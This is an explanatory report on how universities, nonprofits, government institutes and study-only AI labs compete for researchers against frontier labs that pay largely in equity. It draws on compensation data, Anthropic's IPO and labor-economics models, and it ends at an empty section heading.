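# Pay and recruiting for AI research organizations without equity or products

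## Which AI research organizations have no equity to offer, and why?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Like most technology companies, frontier labs pay their researchers partly in money and partly in equity, meaning ownership in the company. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes compete for many of the same researchers, but they have no equity to offer because nobody owns shares in them. Labs that train large models only to study them are rarer, and they have much the same problem for a different reason.

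The pay gap is the difference between what a frontier lab offers a researcher, including equity, and what one of these other employers offers. Equity accounts for most of what is unusual about this gap. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held stock worth a reported $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

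### How equity works as pay

A share is a small piece of a company, so its holder gains when the company becomes more valuable. An employer can give staff shares directly or grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. It can also grant stock options, which give staff the right to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant.

A researcher who joins a company when its shares are worth $10 might receive options to buy 4,800 of them at that price. If the shares rise to $50, she can pay $48,000 for stock worth $240,000. If they fall to $8, she gains nothing from the options, whereas a restricted stock unit would still be worth $8. Other types of equity award exist, mostly for tax reasons. Patel's *Employee Memorandum*, a model letter for companies about to go public, provides for five kinds.

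Staff almost always earn equity gradually, through a schedule called vesting, and lose whatever has not vested when they leave. Law Insider, an online library of legal agreements, reproduces typical contract terms, under which a quarter of the stock vests after one year and the rest vests in installments over the next 36 months. With equal monthly installments, the researcher above earns 1,200 options on her first anniversary and 100 a month from then on. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps 1,800 and loses 3,000. For staff who hold restricted shares instead of options, the same terms let the company buy back unvested shares at the price staff paid, which may be close to nothing.

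At a share price of $50, those 3,000 options are worth $120,000 to her on paper, on top of her salary and any new grants she could expect by staying. Even if a university matched her salary, she would still give up that money by leaving.

Granting equity takes little cash up front. Existing owners bear the cost, since each new share reduces their percentage of the company. They accept this if they think equity will attract people who make the company more valuable. So a company that loses money every year can still pay very well, as long as investors expect large profits eventually.

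### Turning private stock into cash

Stock in a private company is hard to turn into cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, states that no public market existed for the company's main class of stock before the listing. An employee who finds a private buyer may still need the company's cooperation. The terms in Law Insider give the company a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself.

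Many private companies therefore organize share sales for their staff. In these sales, called tender offers, the company sets a window and a price, and employees may sell some of their vested stock to a buyer the company has found. Fortune (2025) reported that large US startups often do this to reward and keep staff, and that OpenAI's October 2025 sale came while Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The company had authorized the sale of more than $10 billion of stock, but staff sold less than that, perhaps because many expected the price to keep rising.

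If so, they were right, because OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by its next big sale, in August 2026. Each share rose by less than that figure suggests because the company had issued new ones in between. Current and former employees sold about $7 billion of stock, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. OpenAI bought these shares itself, while investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had paid for the earlier sales, but in either case employees can sell only if a buyer believes the shares are worth buying.

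The other route to cash is an initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy the shares on an exchange. Even then, staff usually have to wait because of a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a time after the IPO so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Lexis (2018), in a practice guide for lawyers, gave 180 days as the normal length and called other lengths unusual.

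Some companies have since released locked shares in stages. The law firm Cooley (2025) lists several, including the software company Snowflake, which freed 25% of locked shares after 91 days, and the delivery company DoorDash, which freed 40% after the same period. Smaller releases give a company more control over the supply of shares and can help staff who owe tax when their stock units vest. They do not always protect the share price, and in some cases Cooley found several small dips instead of one large one.

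Anthropic's listing departed sharply from a flat 180-day lock-up. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, and current and former staff and consultants, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Those shares would be worth about $28 billion at the closing price of $88.30 two days later. Another 303 million shares, including some held by other locked-up investors, can be sold from December 15, and further batches follow through the next year. Holders who wait risk a fall in the price. The shares opened at $111.50, so those that were not sold on the first morning had lost about a fifth of their market value by that Friday.

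### Four employers without equity

Universities get their money from tuition, research grants and gifts, and public universities also get money from the state. A grant typically pays for particular work over a fixed number of years. If the work proves very valuable, the grant does not grow, and the researcher has no stake in it that gains value. Professors can own shares in companies they found, and many universities give inventors part of the royalties on their patents. These can be lucrative, but they depend on a business outside the university, so they don't help to hire someone whose research will never become a product.

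A nonprofit has no owners. It may take in more than it spends, but the law forbids it to distribute the surplus to the people who run it, and it must use the money for its purpose. Because no one can hold a claim on its future profits, it has no shares to offer employees. It can pay salaries and bonuses, within limits that tax law sets.

It is easy to confuse a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation, which is what Anthropic is. Both write a public purpose into their founding documents. A public benefit corporation, though, has stockholders, and Anthropic describes a duty to balance their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct affects. It can therefore pay in stock like any other company. (Shares do not always amount to pay: Anthropic also planned a special class of employee stock that carries a few voting rights and no economic ones.)

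A government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has no equity to offer because it is part of a government, which has no shares. Civil service pay follows published scales so that people in comparable posts earn comparable amounts and taxpayers can see how their money is spent. The US government, for instance, pays most of its white-collar staff on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades with ten steps in each. A manager who wants to hire a particular engineer can argue for a higher step or for an exception for scarce skills.

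A study-only lab trains or holds large models to learn from them, and does not release or sell them. If it is part of a university, a nonprofit or a government, it inherits their rules. Unlike the other organizations, it could also be an ordinary company and issue stock options. But the options would be worth very little, because a share price depends on the profits that buyers expect, and the lab has given up the obvious source of them. It might try to sell what it learns, such as a promising drug target, but it would probably have to patent its findings or keep them secret. That could make recruiting harder, because a lab that cannot pay in stock may need to offer the freedom to publish to attract people.

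### Why a study-only lab needs so many researchers

The reasoning behind such a lab comes largely from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI studying what happens inside neural networks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts him among the first to attempt this systematically. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his thinking, including a proposal called "microscope AI."

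The usual plan for advanced AI is to build agents, systems that act in the world. With a microscope, people instead train a model to predict a body of data, examine its internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. In Olah's example, ordinary users want translations from Google Translate, but a microscope would give linguists access to everything the system had learned about language by training to translate. The safety argument is that a model that only predicts and isn't connected to the world has fewer ways to do harm than an agent. This depends on researchers being able to check that the model is only predicting, which was an unsolved problem when Hubinger wrote.

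This research takes a lot of labor. A frontier lab can serve a finished model to millions of customers without hiring a researcher for each one, but a study-only lab gets nothing out of a model until someone has understood part of it. Olah thought that a network could in principle be turned into human-readable code, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, and that producing it might mean inspecting every neuron. Software can take over some of this work, so the number of people required is uncertain. Someone still has to choose what to look for and judge whether an explanation is right, and few people have practice at it. To enlarge the supply, Olah suggested retraining neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to trace circuits in living things.

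Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. According to Hubinger, Olah was mostly betting on other uses of the same research, such as auditing a model for faults before its release. Hubinger was a little more hopeful and thought that a group of developers with a strong lead might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time. These doubts also matter for hiring, since a researcher who takes a pay cut for a plan presumably wants the plan to have a chance. The people best qualified to carry it out can also find work elsewhere. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, where researchers who study the insides of models receive stock.

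A study-only lab has no equity to offer because it has committed never to deploy its models. A lab that simply has no product *yet* can offer equity, and that equity may turn out to be worth a fortune. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners in 2024, raised billions of dollars while it had nothing to sell. Its investors were betting on what it might sell one day, which is enough to give shares a price. If a study-only lab softened its commitment to "not for now," its shares might be worth something too, but everyone who held them would have a financial reason to want the models on the market.

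### Taking less money for a better job

An employer that pays poorly can still recruit, because people also care about the work itself, their colleagues and what the work achieves. In *Of Wages and Profit in the different Employments of Labour and Stock*, Adam Smith (1776) argued that the total advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same neighborhood must be equal or "continually tending to equality." If one job were better than the rest, people would crowd into it until it lost its advantage. Smith's argument assumes that everyone is free to choose an occupation and to change it.

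Economists call the resulting difference in pay a compensating differential, meaning the pay a worker gives up or demands because of features of the job other than money. Employers have to pay extra for night shifts but can pay less for jobs that people enjoy or admire. If a researcher turns down $500,000 a year at a company for $200,000 at a nonprofit, and $200,000 is the least the nonprofit could have paid to get her, its other attractions are worth $300,000 a year to her. A colleague with the same offers might value those attractions at only $50,000 a year and take the company's job.

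Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls the model of compensating wage differentials a cornerstone of labor economics but reports that attempts to estimate it have had persistent trouble with credibility. One reason is that very able people tend to get jobs that are both pleasant and well paid, so a plain comparison of salaries can make it look as if pleasant work pays more. Following the same workers from job to job removes some of this bias, but other biases remain. Estimates for AI research face the same difficulty, because the salaries of people who already work at nonprofits don't show what they turned down, or whether a frontier lab had made them an offer at all. They show even less about the researchers who turned the nonprofit down, whom it would have to win over in order to grow.

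## How much do frontier labs pay, and how much of it is equity?

An ordinary offer to a research scientist at a frontier lab was probably roughly $1 million a year in 2025, most of it in equity. Outsiders can only estimate what a researcher gives up by turning down such an offer, because the labs rarely publish their offers in full. Most of the larger numbers in the press don't measure offers. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025 is an accounting cost, and Anthropic's $44 million per employee is the market value of stock that people hold and mostly have not sold.

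### What an offer contains

Salaries for many jobs at OpenAI start above $200,000, not including equity, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. A software engineering intern earns $60 an hour, equivalent to about $125,000 a year.

Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that a research scientist might receive $2 million to $4 million of stock at a Series D startup, which is at roughly its fourth big fundraising round. If the stock vests over the usual four years, it adds $500,000 to $1 million a year. With a salary of $200,000, equity would be 71% to 83% of total pay. This is one investor's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic are well past Series D, so their senior researchers probably get higher salaries and more stock.

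Company accounts give a firmer split between cash and stock, though only for one office. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Wages and salaries were £87.3 million, or about £794,000 per person. Share awards were £168 million, or about £1.5 million per person, and made up 65% of the total.

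That average salary is several times the starting salaries in OpenAI's job advertisements. The average may include bonuses, or the office may have unusually many senior researchers, although it also does sales and marketing. Either way, a nonprofit would need more than £700,000 a year per person to match just the cash part of these packages.

### OpenAI's stock-based compensation

Stock-based compensation is the cost a company reports for the equity it grants staff. The company estimates a grant's value on the grant date, then spreads that amount over the vesting period. A $4 million grant of restricted stock units that vests over four years therefore adds $1 million a year to reported costs, even if the shares triple or lose most of their value. The reported cost is a fairly good guide to what the company has been promising staff, but a poor guide to how rich they have become.

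OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. The Wall Street Journal compared this with what 18 large technology companies paid in the year before they went public. OpenAI's average was about 34 times the typical figure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. (Fore puts Google's average at about a quarter of a million dollars after inflation, which would make the ratio six.)

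The gap is smaller as a share of revenue, because OpenAI has much more revenue per employee than most of those companies had. Stock-based compensation was 46.2% of revenue at OpenAI, compared with 32.6% at Palantir, 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook. The average for the 18 companies was around 6%.

The OpenAI percentage relied on a projection for 2025 that proved about right. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives revenue of $13.07 billion, from the company's audited accounts. The 46.2% share is then $6.04 billion, or $1.51 million for each of 4,000 people.

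OpenAI would have found it hard to pay this in cash. It made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and ended the year with just under $25 billion in cash. Another $6 billion in salaries would have used about a quarter of that.

OpenAI's stock compensation cost $4.4 billion in 2024, more than five times the year before and equal to 119% of revenue, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*. In the first quarter of 2026 it cost more than $2.3 billion, over double the figure for the same quarter of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Four quarters at that rate would cost more than $9.2 billion.

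The total has grown partly because OpenAI has hired more people, so the average per employee may have risen less, or not at all. If OpenAI has 4,000 employees, $9.2 billion is an average of $2.3 million each, but if it has about 6,100, the average is still $1.5 million.

OpenAI has told investors that it expects stock-based compensation to fall below 10% of revenue by the end of the decade. That depends on revenue growing enormously, because OpenAI also expects the dollar cost to rise. The Decoder reports an increase of $3 billion every year through 2030, while Calcalist reports an increase of $3 billion by 2030. The early 2026 figure of $9.2 billion fits The Decoder's version, because it would already be about $3 billion more than in 2025.

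### Meta's offers and what followed

Meta made the largest offers of 2025 while rebuilding its AI research group. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, offered some people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 of OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder.

Accounts of the size of Meta's 2025 offers conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta that month, denied receiving one. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that only a small number of senior people were getting offers on that scale, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that might be worth $1.5 billion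 over at least six years. Meta called the description inaccurate.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. A $100 million signing bonus is mostly paid up front, whereas $100 million of stock vesting over four years is $25 million a year for as long as the researcher stays. The largest totals can also assume that she meets every bonus target and that the share price rises. Even the lower figures apply to a few dozen people at most, so they are a bad guide to what an ordinary research scientist turns down. They matter more to a new lab that needs a well-known scientist to lead it.

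Meta's hiring also affected pay elsewhere. The Information reported that OpenAI afterwards signaled it would raise pay for some employees. In December 2025, OpenAI also dropped its requirement that staff stay six months before any of their equity vested, according to Calcalist.

A cliff is a waiting period before any equity vests, and the standard contract has a one-year cliff. A researcher with 4,800 options and a one-year cliff gets nothing if she leaves after five months. If the same options vest monthly over four years with no cliff, she keeps 500 of them. Removing the cliff makes it less risky to try a frontier lab for a few months, but it also means researchers give up less equity when they leave early.

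### What Anthropic's staff held at the listing

Anthropic's IPO on November 19, 2026 gave its employees' equity a public price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes the number of awards from the company's final prospectus. Staff held options on about 1.774 billion shares, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and about 1.027 billion restricted stock units. At the offer price of $83, the sum is:

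- Options: 1.774 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $142.1 billion
- Restricted stock units: 1.027 billion × $83 = $85.2 billion
- Total: $227.3 billion, or $42.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees

The more widely reported figures of $232 billion and $44 million leave out the $5.2 billion that staff would pay to exercise their options. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an earlier version of the filing listed over 1.1 billion awards other than options. With that count, the total after exercise costs is about $235 billion. All these totals are before tax.

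More than a third of this equity was in restricted stock units that had not vested by the day of the listing, because their holders had not yet worked long enough. The holders would receive those shares only if they stayed.

The total probably also includes awards held by former staff. The prospectus gives only the overall number of awards, and people who leave a company can often keep vested options for a time. Cameron writes of "current and former employees," and Anthropic's rules for first-day sales covered both groups. If so, dividing the total by the number of current employees would overstate the average. But the total leaves out any shares that staff already owned outright, for instance by exercising options earlier.

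The seven founders' shares are separate from staff equity. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Those shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Some of the largest figures in the news combine founders' and staff holdings, including the $430 billion in the headline of Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, which is based on the first day's closing price of $97.17. Fore also reports that the total fell to about $350 billion when the shares dropped to around $88, but the same holdings would be worth about $392 billion at that price.

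The $44 million average also hides how unequal the holdings are. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. If so, the median employee held only a little more than $10 million. Still, IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts the number of paper millionaires at about 5,100, or 96% of the workforce.

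These estimates come from models because Anthropic has not published individual holdings, and they have changed considerably. Hill earlier predicted that only 50 people would have more than $100 million, according to The Daily Signal's *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses*. Anthropic's latest valuation was then $965 billion, and the listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. For that rise alone to increase the number from 50 to 600, some 550 employees would have needed between about $64 million and $100 million beforehand. It seems more likely that Hill changed its assumptions. CNBC's count was lower, at 400 or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

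### Why new recruits should expect less

Anthropic's early employees became rich because they received stock when the company was worth far less. A company normally decides how many dollars of stock to offer a recruit, then divides by the current share price to get the number of shares. As the price rises, the same dollar amount buys fewer shares.

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*), and its valuation was $965 billion by May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The table shows what $1 million of stock granted at each valuation would have been worth at the offer price in November.

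| Date of grant | Anthropic's valuation | Value of a $1 million grant at the listing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24.4 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.6 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1 million |

The upper two values are somewhat too high because Anthropic issued new shares, which made each old share a smaller part of the company, but the difference is still very large. For a grant made at the listing to grow as much as the one from March 2025, Anthropic would need to be worth about $36 trillion. Apple, the most valuable company, was worth $5.12 trillion at the time.

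Most of Anthropic's staff joined during this rise. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so more than four-fifths of its workforce had been there less than two years when it listed. Those who joined in early 2025 could still become very wealthy, but those who joined in the autumn of 2026 mostly could not, unless their grants were very large.

The pay gap facing an organization without equity depends on whom it wants to hire. For someone choosing a first job, it competes with a new grant, perhaps worth a few million dollars over four years. For someone already at Anthropic, it also competes with their unvested stock. The restricted stock units alone are worth about $16 million per employee at the offer price.

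### From paper wealth to money

Employees who sell early can miss most of the gain. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares at the $61.5 billion valuation from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million, The Decoder reported. Stock sold for the full $2 million would have been worth tens of millions of dollars at the listing.

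Anthropic let each person sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of its listing, with another 35% to become available after it reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. Someone with the average holding could sell about $4.4 million of stock at the offer price, before tax, and the value of the rest would depend on the market.

AI shares had been falling before Anthropic's listing, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on November 5 alone. Technology shares fell again after its debut, IANS reported. Anthropic's own shares fell from $97.17 at the first day's close to about $88 within days.

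A fall like this hardly matters to someone with options at $2.91, who would still make money if the shares lost 95% of their offer price. A recruit who joined at $97.17 would have options not worth exercising, or restricted stock units worth 9% less. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking job candidates what they would do if its stock went to zero.

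Analysts disagree about whether further growth is likely. In *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, Dina (2026) reports that the five analysts who had rated the stock a buy by the first day of trading expected it to reach about $116 on average, and that one of them, Needham, expected $150. Gerry Tsoukalas, a management professor at Oxford, told Cameron that the valuation assumes Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything." David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's business model "terribly unprofitable."

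A recruit who agrees with the optimists should not simply add the growth she expects to the value of the offer, because now that the company is listed, a university researcher who thinks the shares will reach $150 can buy them at the same price. The recruit's advantage, besides getting the shares without paying for them, is that her grant uses today's price to fix the number of shares she will earn over the next four years. If the price triples, the shares she has yet to earn triple in value, and if it collapses, she can leave for another job.

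## When would a researcher accept the lower offer?

A researcher with two offers should take the lower-paid one if its other attractions are worth at least the difference in pay. As a formula, she accepts if

nonprofit salary + V ≥ lab salary + equity × (1 − d)

V is the most money she would give up each year to have the nonprofit's mission, research freedom and model access instead of the lab's. The discount d accounts for the risk that the stock falls or that she leaves before it vests. Economists have estimated parts of V by comparing job offers with and without publishing rights, and from field experiments on mission.

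Suppose a nonprofit offers a researcher $450,000 a year and a frontier lab offers her $350,000 in cash plus $1.2 million in equity. She takes a quarter off the equity because she might leave early, then a fifth off the remainder for risk. The total discount is 40%, so the equity is worth $720,000 to her and the whole lab offer is worth $1.07 million. The nonprofit's offer is $620,000 lower, a gap equal to 58% of the lab offer. She should join the nonprofit only if V is at least $620,000.

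The answer depends heavily on how much she discounts the stock. At a lab with no waiting period before vesting, such as OpenAI, she might deduct nothing for the chance of leaving early, and the gap would grow to $860,000. If she counts the stock at face value, the gap is $1.1 million.

Economists usually justify the deduction for risk by arguing that employees have too much of their wealth in one company. If that worried employees a lot, they would exercise options early and sell the shares. *Why do Employees Exercise Stock Options Early?* (Murphy and Vance, 2019) examined more than 10,500 exercises by over 3,800 employees of five companies, using local house prices as a rough measure of their other wealth. It found "scant evidence" that people exercised to spread their risk. Employees may still dislike the risk, but a nonprofit probably shouldn't count on a large discount, especially if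 the lab's shares trade on an exchange and staff can sell them as they vest.

### Wealth and unvested stock

Extra money usually matters less to people who already have plenty. A common assumption is that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million.

Over four years, the lab offer above is worth $2.48 million more than the nonprofit's. Ignoring tax, spending and investment returns, a researcher who starts with $100,000 would have $4.38 million after four years at the lab, 2.3 times the $1.9 million she would have at the nonprofit. A researcher who starts with $20 million would be only 11% richer at the lab. On the doubling assumption, the extra pay matters about eight times as much to the first researcher. If both care equally about the mission, the second will give up far more pay for it.

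Sherwin Rosen, the economist most associated with the modern theory of compensating differentials, expected this pattern. He argued that workers who could earn more would give up some of that pay for better working conditions (quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics*, 2012).

Debt can make a researcher less likely to accept the lower offer. In the early 2000s, a highly selective university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants. *Constrained After College* (Rothstein and Rouse, 2007) used this change to measure how debt affects graduates' job choices. Debt led graduates to take substantially higher-salary jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid "public interest" jobs. Graduates who can borrow freely against future earnings should barely react to a modest debt, so the result suggests that many cannot. A young researcher may therefore turn down a nonprofit whose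 mission she values because she needs the money now.

Anthropic's listing made thousands of people rich on paper, and many of them are qualified for the jobs that nonprofits want to fill. Their unvested stock makes them harder to hire. Suppose the researcher in the example joined the lab two years ago and its share price has since tripled. The stock due to vest in each of the next two years is now worth $3.6 million, or $2.16 million after the same 40% discount. Moving to the nonprofit would cost her $2.06 million a year. If she waits until the grant vests and the lab then offers her a new one worth $1.2 million a year, the gap falls back to $620,000.

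People seem to time their departures this way. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that the quitting rate among employees with options rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. It estimates that the options had delayed departures by three to five months. *The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that turnover falls after a company grants options to much of its staff, then rises in the third year by as much as it had fallen in total.

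*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018) found that when a change in accounting rules prompted 723 firms to drop their vesting periods, chief executives could take 33% more of their options with them, and their voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21%. Researchers may behave differently, but it would help a nonprofit recruiting from a frontier lab to ask a candidate when her largest grant finishes vesting. Monthly vesting and regular new grants make a good time to leave harder to find, since some stock is always about to vest.

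### How many people need to be willing?

A nonprofit doesn't have to persuade the average researcher. Rosen's theory of equalizing differences, set out in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, explains how workers with different tastes end up in different jobs. *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams 2015), presents a simple version in which workers choose between clean jobs and jobs with dirty air. Everyone faces the same difference in pay, but workers differ in how much extra pay they would need to put up with the dirt. Those who need less than the pay difference take the dirty jobs, and the others take the clean ones.

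The pay difference settles where the number of people willing to do the dirty jobs equals the number of those jobs. It therefore equals the extra pay that makes the marginal worker indifferent between the two kinds of job. Most people in either kind are not close to indifferent and would stay where they are if pay changed a little.

In AI research, the nonprofit offers the clean job, and it needs enough people whose V exceeds the pay gap. Williams works through a case with normally distributed tastes, and the same method gives a rough idea of the numbers here. Suppose 2,000 researchers could do the work and V averages $200,000 among them. The table shows how many would accept at different pay gaps, depending on how much V varies. All the inputs are invented.

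| Pay gap | Willing if the standard deviation of V is $250,000 | Willing if it is $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $860,000 | 8 | 99 |
| $620,000 | 93 | 294 |
| $400,000 | 424 | 617 |
| $200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a pay gap of $620,000, the more varied group supplies three times as many recruits, although its average researcher is no keener on nonprofit work. Tastes do appear to vary a good deal in the wider labor market. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for. Features of the job other than money accounted for half of the variation in what the same worker would be paid at different employers.

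Ninety-three people could staff a small institute, but no single employer would get all of them, because it would have to find them and compete for them with other organizations that also lack equity.

Growth is also expensive. To attract 424 people, the nonprofit would have to raise its salary from $450,000 to $670,000, narrowing the gap to $400,000. Because it can't see each person's V, it would probably have to pay the higher salary to the first 93 too. Its payroll would rise from $42 million to $284 million, an increase of about $730,000 for each additional person.

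The first recruits are also a poor guide to the next ones. With the smaller spread, the 93 who accept at $620,000 have an average V of about $723,000, compared with $200,000 among all 2,000 researchers. A director who planned an expansion from a survey of nonprofit staff would be relying on the first figure, and would greatly overestimate V among the researchers still to be recruited.

### When do the ablest leave first?

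Rosen's simple model treats all workers as equally productive. The Roy model, which comes from a 1951 paper on occupational choice, drops that assumption. Roy imagined a community of rabbit hunters and fishermen and asked whether the people best suited to fishing would choose to fish. *Self-selection* (Williams, 2015) explains a later version by the economist George Borjas, who used it to study who emigrates. That version applies just as well to researchers who leave a university for a frontier lab.

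Two things determine who goes. One is the correlation between what a person's skills earn in the two places. The other is how widely pay varies in each, measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm of pay. Those who leave come disproportionately from the top of both pay distributions if

correlation > spread of pay at the university ÷ spread of pay at the lab

If the spread of pay is 0.2 at the university and 0.8 at the lab, the university loses its most able people whenever the correlation is above 0.25. Employers with fixed pay scales are especially exposed, because when all their staff earn about the same, even a low correlation is enough.

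Suppose a university pays a typical researcher $200,000 a year and its best one $300,000, while a lab offers them $800,000 and $3 million, after discounting the equity. By staying, the typical researcher would give up $600,000 a year and the best one $2.7 million. If both value academic life at $700,000 a year, the typical researcher stays and the best one leaves.

Rosen's point about earning capacity counts against this. The best researcher might care more about her working conditions because she could be rich with either offer. But the university would keep her only if her V were nearly four times her typical colleague's.

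If skills that pay well at the university pay poorly at the lab, and vice versa, the people who leave the university for the lab tend to be below average by the university's standards and above average by the lab's. So an organization can limit the harm from departures by hiring for abilities that labs don't pay much for. This is harder for a study-only lab, which needs many of the same engineers to train its models.

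The evidence for the Roy model is mixed. In the late nineteenth century, incomes were more unequal in Norway than in the United States, so the model predicts that Norwegians with poorer prospects would be more likely to move to the United States. Williams reports that this was true of men born in towns, but the results for men born in the countryside were less clear. Studies of recent migration have also given mixed results.

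### Matching the mission to the worker

Rosen and Roy explain who takes a job. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), ask how an employer should pay workers who care about its mission. In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project that is more likely to succeed if she works harder. The employer can't observe her effort directly, so it pays a bonus for success. A worker who believes in the mission also gets a nonfinancial benefit from success, which Besley and Ghatak call her motivation. Her effort depends on the sum of bonus and motivation, so each dollar's worth of motivation can replace a dollar of bonus.

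When the worker has good alternatives elsewhere, the employer's best choice is

bonus = √(2 × (value of her best alternative − fixed wage)) − motivation

The square root is the bonus that an unmotivated worker with the same alternative would need. If that bonus is $500,000 and a researcher's motivation is worth $300,000, a mission-driven employer can pay her a bonus of $200,000. If competition then raises the unmotivated worker's bonus to $800,000, the mission-driven employer must pay $500,000. The profit-seeking employer's bonus has risen by 60% and the mission-driven employer's by 150%. Motivation reduces the bonus by a fixed amount, so it offsets a smaller share of the bonus as frontier labs raise their pay.

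Workers can also favor different missions. One researcher may want to prevent AI disasters, while another wants to understand how intelligence works. Both might like a study-only lab, but the pay cut each would accept would depend on the lab's purpose. An employer can pay workers less if they share its particular purpose, and it also gets more effort from them if their alternatives are poor.

An employer can also reduce the bonus its staff need by moving its mission toward what they want. If a donor makes funding conditional on a change of mission, staff may become less motivated, and the organization then has to pay them more or accept less effort.

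Besley and Ghatak cite studies that found for-profit US hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit ones do. This fits the model, but it concerns the kind of pay and doesn't show how much less people will accept to work for a mission.

### If frontier labs offer the same benefits

Besley and Ghatak assume that workers get only money from a profit-seeking employer's success, though they acknowledge that private firms often adopt missions. Anthropic has a stated public purpose and employs researchers to study how models work internally, so the assumption fails for at least some of the people a nonprofit wants to hire.

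The acceptance condition still holds, but V includes only the value of what the nonprofit offers beyond what the lab does. Suppose a researcher values the nonprofit's mission, freedom and access at $700,000 a year. If the lab offers her nothing comparable, she accepts the nonprofit's $450,000. If she values the lab's mission, freedom and access at $400,000, V is only $300,000, and the nonprofit would have to pay $770,000. When the lab has much better models and more computing power, V could be negative. V could also be very large for someone who thinks the lab's work is dangerous, since she would want extra pay to join the lab.

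The theory of equalizing differences also assumes that people can choose either job, and often they can't. Williams describes a study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, who found that American doctors earned about 32% more than dentists. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, and Friedman and Kuznets attributed most of the pay gap to the difficulty of getting into medicine. Similarly, some researchers at nonprofits may have accepted a low salary because no frontier lab made them an offer. In Besley and Ghatak's model, employers can see exactly how motivated each worker is. A real employer has to work out whether an applicant cares about the mission or has no better offer, and the applicant may be a good researcher either way.

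A nonprofit may still have an advantage in making its mission believable. Besley and Ghatak argue that nonprofit status would make no difference if employers could write their mission into an enforceable contract. It matters because an employer might otherwise recruit people with one purpose and later drop it for a more profitable one. A study-only lab's promise never to deploy its models makes its stock options nearly worthless, but the promise could also convince a researcher that her work won't end up in a product she never wanted to build.

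## What has the pay gap done to university AI research?

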